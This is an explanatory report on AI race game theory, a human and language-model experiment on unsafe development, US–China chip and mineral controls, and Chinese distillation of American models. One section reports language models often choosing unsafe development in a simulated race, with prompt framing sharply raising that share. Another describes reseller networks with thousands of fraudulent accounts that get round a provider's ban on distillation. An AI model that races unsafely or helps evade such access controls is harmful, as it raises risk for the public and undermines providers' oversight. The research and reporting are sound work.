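The payoff columns compare only outcomes in which both firms make the same choice. They can't show whether one firm would want to change its choice alone, so the last column has to come from the equilibrium cutoffs that Fudenberg and Koh derive. The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.10 here, and the upper one is (1 − g)α, or 0.25.

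When the hazard is below 0.10, the firms can sustain only racing. Both prefer racing together to pacing together, and either can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does. An agreement to pace would not last because both firms would do better by racing.

At hazards between 0.10 and 0.25, both firms would be better off if both paced, but each will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. A firm that is level with a racing rival gains no safety by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. A leader that slows down can reduce the danger for a while, but at these hazards the added safety isn't worth losing its lead.

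Above 0.25, pacing is the only equilibrium, and racing at all times no longer is one. Disaster is so likely that a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival never does.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A firm that drops from full speed to g by itself gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If its rival slows too, the firm gets some of that back, since a slower rival takes less from it. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit growth, the wider the range of hazards at which two firms can be stuck in a race that neither wants.

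At a hazard of 0.05, disaster comes after 20 periods on average, and it is certain eventually if the firms race forever. They race anyway because they give little weight to profits that far off. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits as the cost of disaster, and they note that firms that cared about harm to society would find it easier to slow down. Racing can therefore be good for both rivals and terrible for everyone else, which is different from the rivals weakening each other.

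Firms can also race past the point where slowing down is worthwhile. The danger continues during a pause until safety catches up, so a long pause is risky and also reduces growth. At a hazard of 0.20, Fudenberg and Koh's formula for the value of waiting implies that two evenly matched firms should stop only if they are less than about 0.58 above the threshold. If both race, they reach that point in just over one period. After that, each does better to keep racing, although both would have preferred never to start.

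Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because it lets pacing firms grow faster. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.04 and 0.10, and a hazard of 0.20 would rule out the racing equilibrium. If the hazard rises as firms get further ahead of safety, more patient firms are more willing to pace.

### Hidden progress

In the analysis so far, each firm can see how capable its rival is. In practice AI firms have internal models they haven't released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until a capability is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it produces neither profit nor danger.

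The lag makes cheating more attractive. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival notices. The rival can then start racing too but can't undo the lead. In the example with a hazard of 0.20, the paper's formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 3.2 periods. At a hazard of 0.12, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, the limit is about 0.46. Pacing can't last at hazards below the lower cutoff, however short the lag is, and can last with any lag at hazards above the upper cutoff. Joint racing is an equilibrium at any lag.

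Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends heavily on secrecy. When firms can see each other's progress immediately, two firms that start level on the threshold can sustain pacing whenever both prefer it to racing. They may fail to coordinate, but they don't face a prisoner's dilemma. If they see each other's progress only after a long enough lag, and the hazard is moderate, both still prefer pacing, but neither can rely on the other to keep to it because each would gain by cheating.

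Information has the opposite effect in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, where knowing too much about a rival's progress makes disaster more likely. This is probably because their teams choose a level of safety only once, so information can tempt them to cut corners but can't help them respond to a rival that cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, and the prospect of a response deters them from cheating. Real developers can also change course, so the later model is more realistic on this point. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress.

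### When racing would shrink both sides' profits

Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is greater than β, so a firm's own progress helps it more than equal progress by its rival hurts it. With the values above, each unit of joint progress raises both firms' profits by about 22%. Until a disaster happens, racing therefore makes both firms richer instead of weakening them.

Profits would shrink on both sides only if β were greater than α. Fudenberg and Koh do not analyse that case, so the right-hand column below extends their formula by swapping the two values. Each figure is a firm's profit after one unit of progress by the firms named, starting from a profit of 1 and leaving out the risk of disaster.

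| | α = 0.5, β = 0.3 | α = 0.3, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm advances | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both advance | 1.22 | 0.82 |
| It advances alone | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| Only its rival advances | 0.74 | 0.61 |

In both columns, a firm earns more by advancing, whatever its rival does. When α is larger than β, the game is a Deadlock, and both firms gain when both advance. When β is larger, it is a prisoner's dilemma in which each unit of joint progress multiplies profits by about 0.82. After five units, both firms' profits would be down to about 37% of their starting level, so the firms would weaken each other even if AI were perfectly safe.

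Which case applies depends partly on where the customers come from. If better AI models mostly attract people who weren't paying for AI before, α should be larger. If the firms mostly take customers from each other by cutting prices, β could be larger. Sales at both OpenAI and Anthropic grew during 2026, which is easier to explain if α is larger. But higher sales don't necessarily mean higher profits, and a two-player model without development costs leaves out spending on chips and electricity. Both firms could become poorer even with α above β if the cost of keeping up grew faster than the income it brought in.

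For governments, α and β would have to measure something other than profit. A government that cares only about its position relative to its rival has α equal to β, so it gains nothing when both sides race. It therefore has no reason to accept any shared risk from racing, but it would still fear being the only one to slow down.

### What people and language models did in a repeated race

These models assume that players calculate correctly, but real decision-makers may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which pairs of people recruited online played as companies, choosing between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each round had the Deadlock payoffs described earlier, so unsafe development always earned more within that round.

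In each round, unsafe development moves a company one and a half steps forward, while safe development moves it one. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they are level. A company that wins or ties then risks a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

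If two companies always develop safely, each can expect a payoff of 59. If neither ever develops safely, each can expect about 61 when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 when it is 60% and 7 when it is 90%. Racing together therefore leaves both slightly better off at the lowest of these risks and much worse off at the other two.

The researchers also worked out which of four simple strategies would be stable: always safe, always unsafe, start safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start unsafe and then copy it. At 60%, always unsafe is still stable, even though it leaves both companies with less than half of what they could have had. At 90%, the only stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival.

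Participants in the experiment often played unsafe at every level of risk. The researchers had predicted that participants would be more careful when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that those more willing to gamble would take more risks in the race. The data supported neither prediction.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and the clearest was that people tended to copy their rivals. When a player was level and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

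The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. Players who were behind were more likely to play unsafe when both had just played safe, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to play unsafe. These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as cause and effect.

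The experiment can't show that competition makes people reckless, because every participant had a competitor. It also doesn't test the shared catastrophe that is central to the other models, because a setback hurt only the company that suffered it. It does suggest that unsafe behaviour by one rival can spread to the other, which might start a race that neither wants.

In August 2026, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared the results with the data from the human experiment. These are the average shares of unsafe choices in the first five rounds:

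| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano (OpenAI) | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (OpenAI) | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models (Google) | 73–83% |

The averages combine very different ways of playing. GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 12 to 15% of its choices at every level of risk. Gemini 3 Flash did so in all its choices at the lowest risk and 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the choices with the best combined payoff for two players, playing unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at high risk. People varied much more than any of the models, and their choices overlapped with the patterns of several models.

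These figures are weak evidence about real AI developers. Instructions in the prompt could outweigh every other factor. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also question how well language models follow the game. In their detailed comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model not in the table, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

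### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Many people who think an AI race is unavoidable treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Katzke and Futerman and by Young, that instead call it a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. According to this argument, a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) raises the risk of a great-power war and of losing control of the AI. Either would ruin the winner as well as the loser, so each side should prefer to hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too.

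Abraham and colleagues' payoffs make it possible to say how confident it would have to be. A country should stay at baseline if the probability that its rival will do the same is greater than

(0.5 − x)(A − B)/c

In the example, this is 20 divided by c. If c is 60, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. If c is 30, it needs to be at least 67% confident. If c is 10, the formula gives 200%, so no amount of trust is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The value of c therefore determines which of the two games the rivals are playing, and they could move from one to the other as their view of the danger changes.

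The cost c is the harm a disaster would do multiplied by the probability that acceleration causes one. If each country would lose 200 in a disaster, twice what it gains by being first, the probability has to exceed 10% before the race becomes a stag hunt. If each would lose 2,000, the probability only has to exceed 1%. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore disagree about whether the race is a stag hunt, if only one of them thinks extinction is far worse than losing to a rival.

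Restraint may also mean different things in different models. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives even if both countries hold back, and one of them still comes second. A country that dreads coming second therefore has a reason to accelerate even against a cautious rival. If restraint instead means that nobody builds AGI, nobody comes second, and fear of losing matters only to a country that doubts its rival will keep to the agreement.

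Roussel and colleagues model that kind of pause, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If the harm from losing control is great enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is small, both race, and this is most likely when they are almost equally capable. In between there is a stag hunt. The model also includes a fourth possibility that the usual debate leaves out. A leader that is likely to win anyway may pause, while its rival keeps racing because it sees its only chance to overtake. Building trust wouldn't solve that problem, because the rival would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped.

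In their model, pausing becomes more attractive if the winner's advantage is smaller or if there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They admit that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present, but argue that governments are coming to see the danger as greater. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is weak evidence of what the American government believes, and it has no bearing on what the Chinese government believes. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

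The beliefs of the less worried side matter most. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks. Suppose instead that one thinks c is 30 and the other thinks it is 10. The less worried country will accelerate whatever its rival does, and the more worried one, knowing this, will accelerate too. The race is a stag hunt only if both sides fear the disaster enough and each knows that the other does.

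A rival's response to a real slowdown is better evidence than its public statements of whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a rival that plans to race has every reason to sound cautious. Some AI firms did pause work in 2026. If a rival can see that the other side has slowed down and slows down too, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is probably the wrong model. If it keeps racing, the evidence is less conclusive, because a player in a stag hunt who doesn't expect the pause to last would also keep racing.

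## Chip controls, Chinese countermeasures and the countries in between

In most two-player models of the race, each country chooses only how fast to develop its own AI, but the United States and China have also tried to slow each other down. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls, which ban sales abroad or require a license for them, to keep the best AI chips out of China. China has responded by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs, and later by refusing some of the chips the United States was still willing to sell. Much of the dispute now concerns other countries, especially in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies rent chips they can't buy.

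### From a chip to a training run

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, which developers spread over thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips. If a training run needs 10 million chip-hours, a company with 20,000 chips can finish it in about three weeks, while a company with 750 needs about a year and a half. A developer short of chips can also run fewer experiments before the main run and has less capacity to serve customers afterwards.

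Restricting chips alone would give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own, so the United States also restricts the machines that make chips. The first rule, in October 2022, covered both, along with supercomputers, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these rules, tightened them in October 2023 and December 2024. Some of the rules apply to products that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan.

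The United States has also backed away from stricter controls. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. Companies and allied governments protested, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

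### From a mineral to a factory

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, a few of which go into very strong permanent magnets. Manufacturers put these magnets in the motors of cars, robots and missiles, and in the motors that position silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines. Most of the companies that separate and refine the metals and make the magnets are in China. A factory that runs out of magnets may have to stop production, even though magnets account for a tiny share of its costs.

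China is also a leading supplier of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are not rare earths. It produces 99% of the primary low-purity gallium and 36% of the mined antimony worldwide, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use the three metals in semiconductors, satellites and military equipment.

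Mineral controls slow a training run less directly than chip controls do. AI companies buy finished chips, so a shortage of gallium or magnets would have to pass through several suppliers before it reached them. Such a shortage affects other industries sooner. Chinese restrictions on magnets have already affected Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). The American government then has to weigh its lead in AI against complaints from manufacturers who may have little to do with AI.

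### Retaliation and truce

The US Bureau of Industry and Security widened its controls on chipmaking in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the same month.

A larger confrontation followed in 2025. In April, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to more than 140%, and China restricted exports of rare earths. In September, BIS extended the restrictions of its blacklist, the Entity List, to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. China then announced much broader rare earth controls in October. They would have covered some foreign goods with only traces of Chinese rare earths and required case-by-case approval for uses in advanced chipmaking.

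Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. The United States limited its tariffs, and a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the September extension of the blacklist until 9 November 2026. China suspended its new rare earth controls and its minerals ban. According to The Straits Times, the Chinese controls had helped push the United States to back down.

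Each side could complain about the other's conduct afterwards. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarised in Russian in Minval Politika's *Не ошибается ли Китай в оценке текущего момента?*, argues that the United States made most of the concessions. By November 2026, it had gone more than a year without adding a Chinese company to the Entity List, the longest gap since 2008, while China was still limiting deliveries of minerals and magnets.

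China also prepared for the truce to fail. On 7 April 2026, it issued regulations on supply chain security that allow countermeasures against foreign governments' "discriminatory restrictions". Hu Xinyue, an analyst in Singapore, told The Straits Times (*US-China rivalry over AI and chips intensifies ahead of Trump-Xi summit*) that these were China's first regulations devoted to the subject. Hu expected China to use rare earths mainly as leverage in negotiations.

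### Chips that China declined to buy

Nvidia made a less powerful chip, the H20, for the Chinese market. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would ban H20 sales to China, but in July it allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator then barred Chinese companies from buying the chip, citing security concerns. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, suggested that China might have been protecting its own chipmakers or holding out for a better chip.

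If China was holding out for better chips, it succeeded. In December 2025, Trump approved sales to China of the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20 but was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips at the time. The US government would take 25% of the revenue. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, Nvidia could ship at most half as many of these chips to China as to US customers, which limited China to a third of the two countries' combined total.

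But by April, no Chinese company had bought any. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told senators that the Chinese government was trying to keep investment focused on its own industry. In May, China banned imports of some Nvidia chips, Semafor reported. Nvidia disclosed in August that the Chinese government had restricted sales of some H200 products that the US had licensed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). By the end of November, Nvidia had halted shipments of the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H200, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026).

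These refusals make it harder to estimate how much American controls harm China. If Beijing would have kept the H200 out anyway, an American ban on it does China no harm. The controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips are different, because Chinese companies have gone to considerable trouble to use those chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers can bring chips into China, or Chinese companies can rent time on chips in other countries over a network (remote access). As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

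Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed a licence to buy a cluster of Nvidia chips in Malaysia but could apparently rent one legally. The October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly mention selling computing time. In May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies needed a licence for advanced chips anywhere outside the United States, as CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

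Smuggling is illegal, and several cases have reached prosecutors. In 2026, the US Justice Department charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. A White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals. The Chinese government disputed the accusation, and Moonshot did not respond, according to The Straits Times.

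The case with the greatest political effect concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia. American officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, and Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him.

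Huang told Congress in a written statement that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Accounts of his closed-door testimony on 1 December differ. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* states that he conceded that some Nvidia chips had been diverted. Representative Gregory Meeks, who was in the room, told WXXI News that Huang acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China but did not specifically say that they were Nvidia's (*Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Meeks's narrower account is safer to rely on until the committees publish the transcript.

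Together, the cases are good evidence that Chinese companies want American chips, but they are a poor guide to how much of China's computing power comes from smuggling, because prosecutors only see the shipments that somebody detects.

### The remote-access rule

On 16 November 2026, four days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule to restrict the renting of advanced chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

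BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 750 H100s, which is also the figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With that many H100s, the 10-million-hour training run described earlier would take a year and a half.

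Splitting a large job among several sites doesn't avoid the threshold if the sites are "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers but be of little use for a single large training run.

The rule depends on companies checking each other. A chip exporter has to keep records of how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies later also needs permission, even for chips that are already installed, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold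 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies.

The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates now need licences as well, unless the transaction involves only certain approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls.

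The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already covered renting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also states, unusually, that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

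The next day, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, and the foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that week. They had already extended the Busan truce from November to 10 January 2027, and the summit ended without a further extension, according to Miller's *The chip war's next battleground*. But on 24 November, China extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

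| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US controls on Nvidia's most advanced chips | In force |
| H200 sales to China | US licences available, but China restricts purchases and Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November |
| US tariff relief under the truce | Runs until 10 January 2027 |
| China's additional rare earth controls | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
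| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | On hold until 27 January 2027 |

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December. Congress may make a longer truce harder to reach. The Business Times lists bills that would let Congress block chip licences, require location tracking in advanced chips and press allies to stop servicing chipmaking tools in China. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and many want stricter chip controls.

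### Clients or merchants?

Unlike the Afghan rebels in the Cold War, Malaysia and Singapore have no quarrel of their own with either the United States or China. They want investment in data centres, and until November they could attract it by buying American chips and renting them to Chinese companies. They profited from the controls, because Chinese companies able to buy the same chips at home would have had less reason to rent abroad.

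The November rule makes it harder for these countries to do business with both the United States and China. It penalises data centres for taking large Chinese customers, while American companies can keep bringing chips into the same countries. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That might satisfy Washington, but disclosure is a much smaller step than turning Chinese customers away.

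Both rivals also sell AI systems to other governments. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software. The same month, China proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation. Chinese companies offer cheaper technology, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is one such model, and open-source software supports it on Huawei's Ascend chips. An expert quoted by Semafor said the appeal of a Chinese model was getting perhaps 90% of the quality for 10% of the price.

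Governments can combine technology from both sides, for example by running Chinese models on American chips, but they risk antagonising one of them. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a plan to use Huawei AI chips, and her office soon withdrew the statement. GZERO Media argues that many countries prefer to hedge, often siding with one power on defence and the other on trade. *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, in The Straits Times, reports that during his November trip to Asia, Trump sought closer AI cooperation with India, Australia and Japan, along with mineral deals to reduce their dependence on any single supplier. All three have their own reasons to distrust China, so they are closer to allies than to neutral trading partners.

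Third countries also bear some of the losses. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended certain shipments to Chinese customers after the November rule, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. Holland & Knight expects the rule to disrupt Israeli chip designers immediately, because it lets only those with existing approval use an easier route to getting their chips made. These losses are mostly commercial and far less severe than what Afghans suffered in the Cold War.

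### What each side has lost

Huang has valued China's whole AI market at $50 billion and called it "effectively closed" to American industry, though he has a financial interest in making the loss sound large. Nvidia had more than 90% of the Chinese market before the controls tightened in 2023. The same share of a $50 billion market would be about $45 billion of chips a year, which is a rough upper limit on the annual sales Nvidia has lost. The real loss is probably much lower, because Nvidia has struggled to meet demand elsewhere and could sell many of those chips to other customers.

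The trade war had other costs for Americans. US imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and other suppliers replaced roughly two-thirds of that, according to research cited in Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* (2026). Laptops from South-East Asia cost 20% more on average than those that had come from China. Tariffs caused much of this, so the contest over AI explains at most part of it. But such losses can outlast a truce. After the tariffs of 2018–19, American companies took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier, and many companies that have paid to switch may not switch back.

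China's main loss is computing power. In mid-2025, the United States had 74% of the world's AI computing power and China had 14%, according to the Atlantic Council. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes the shortage at Chinese AI companies to American controls, the lower performance and limited supply of Chinese chips, and the companies having much less money than their American rivals. The controls also affect the performance and supply of Chinese chips, but because Chinese start-ups have less money, they would probably have fewer chips than OpenAI even if Nvidia could sell to them freely.

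The effect on Chinese models is harder to see. Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, but Moonshot may have used American chips to build it, so it doesn't show that China can do without them. Washington also accuses several Chinese developers of copying American models without permission. Global Times cites a CNBC report that the gap between the two countries' leading models could widen through 2027. It also quotes a Chinese analyst, Xiang Ligang, who agrees that the gap could last "for quite some time" but expects China to compete on price. The admission is more credible because a state newspaper has little reason to exaggerate the gap. Investors also seem to have taken the November rule seriously, since Miller reports that it caused a slump in Chinese AI stocks.

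### Do the controls slow China or build its chip industry?

Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market, and that they can use the revenue to improve their products and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad. If Chinese developers bought American chips instead, he says, they would depend on American technology. Some evidence supports his argument. Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, and in April 2026 DeepSeek released its first model optimised for Huawei's chips and software.

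Beijing's behaviour counts against Huang's argument. When Washington offered the H20 and then the H200, the Chinese government discouraged or blocked their purchase, which suggests that it would have protected Huawei's home market even without American controls. GZERO Media adds that China already depends on American chips, as the smuggling shows, and is investing heavily in its own anyway. Huang could reply that Beijing learned from the earlier controls not to rely on American suppliers. China's policy of self-sufficiency in chips is older than the 2022 rule, but the controls surely made it more urgent.

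Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that the United States was right not to sell chips to China. According to The Korea Times, he argued that sales would boost China's chip industry, the opposite of Huang's prediction. Amodei also has a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with Anthropic.

A chip industry needs manufacturing machines as well as demand, and the machines are harder for China to replace. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, or 1–2% of estimated American production. Estimates of China's lag in chip manufacturing range from five to fifteen years. Global Times reports that China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in the year to September 2026, but that figure includes older and simpler chips. Xiang says the most advanced lithography machines, which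 print circuits on silicon, remain a bottleneck. Banning chip sales without restricting chipmaking machines would come closest to the outcome that Huang fears.

Both arguments can be right over different periods. Suppose Chinese developers want 100 units of computing power a year and Chinese factories can supply 10. Without controls, the developers buy the other 90 from Nvidia. With controls, they can't get enough, but the factories can sell everything they make, and their output grows by 60% a year. Output then reaches 100 units in about five years. If restrictions on chipmaking tools hold growth to 30%, it takes almost nine. Someone who expects the most important advances in AI within five years should therefore favor the controls much more than someone who expects them in fifteen.

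China's mineral controls have the same weakness. Each time China threatens to cut off supplies, other governments have more reason to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. From January 2027, American defence contractors will face a ban on a range of materials from China, even if Chinese suppliers are cheaper. Gallium and magnets are probably easier to replace than advanced chips, given enough time and money, so China may have less time than America to use its leverage.

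### Applying the four tests

The November BIS rule and China's minerals ban were both clearly aimed at the rival country. BIS wrote that its rule would "undermine the ability" of Chinese companies to train advanced models on American chips. China imposed its ban in retaliation and applied it only to the United States. China's refusal of Nvidia chips is a weaker case, because it makes sense as a way to help Huawei even if it does Nvidia no harm.

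The chip controls have probably left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, though nobody knows how much less. Chinese mineral controls hurt the United States enough in 2025 that it made concessions. Most of that pressure is now on hold.

American chip controls have reduced Nvidia's sales and provoked Chinese retaliation. Whether they are worth it depends on the value of a lead in AI. Senator Tim Scott opened a hearing on 3 December by declaring that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Someone who believes that would consider $45 billion a year a small price, while someone who expects several countries to have similar AI before long would think it buys a temporary advantage and a stronger Huawei. China gave up some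 mineral sales and won the suspension of an American rule it disliked, so its controls may have been worthwhile.

The tariff war of 2025 is a better candidate for mutual weakening than the chip controls, although it was about far more than AI. Both countries lost trade, then agreed to undo much of what they had done.

*Third parties.* Under the November rule, the United States is pressing other countries to stop selling certain goods to China. This is closer to an embargo than to a proxy war, because those countries aren't attacking China on America's behalf. The American and Chinese governments have also restrained themselves for a different reason than the Cold War superpowers did. The American and Soviet economies were largely separate, whereas the United States and China can seriously damage each other by refusing to trade. When China threatened countermeasures on 17 November, the suspension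 of its minerals ban had ten days left. China could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire, but it extended the suspension by two months.

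## Copying models and giving them away

Chinese developers can't buy the best American chips, but they can ask American models questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. In 2026, American companies and officials accused eight Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale without permission. Several of the eight also publish open-weight models, which anyone can run, and this limits what American companies can charge.

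### What distillation can transfer

In the simplest form of copying, a developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Translating the answers with another OpenAI model gave them 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

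Developers also have strong models write out their reasoning step by step, clean errors out of training data and grade a weaker model's attempts, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. Hard grading tasks, such as checking whether a rewritten program still works, require a capable model.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from training competing models on their outputs, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Chinese developers get around the restrictions by buying access from resellers, who spread the traffic over thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that the American companies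 regarded the Chinese developers' activity as a breach of contract.

Distillation never copies a model completely, because a paid service returns the model's text but not its parameters. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes, is especially hard to copy because the student has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power. Distillation therefore reduces a developer's need for chips but doesn't remove it.

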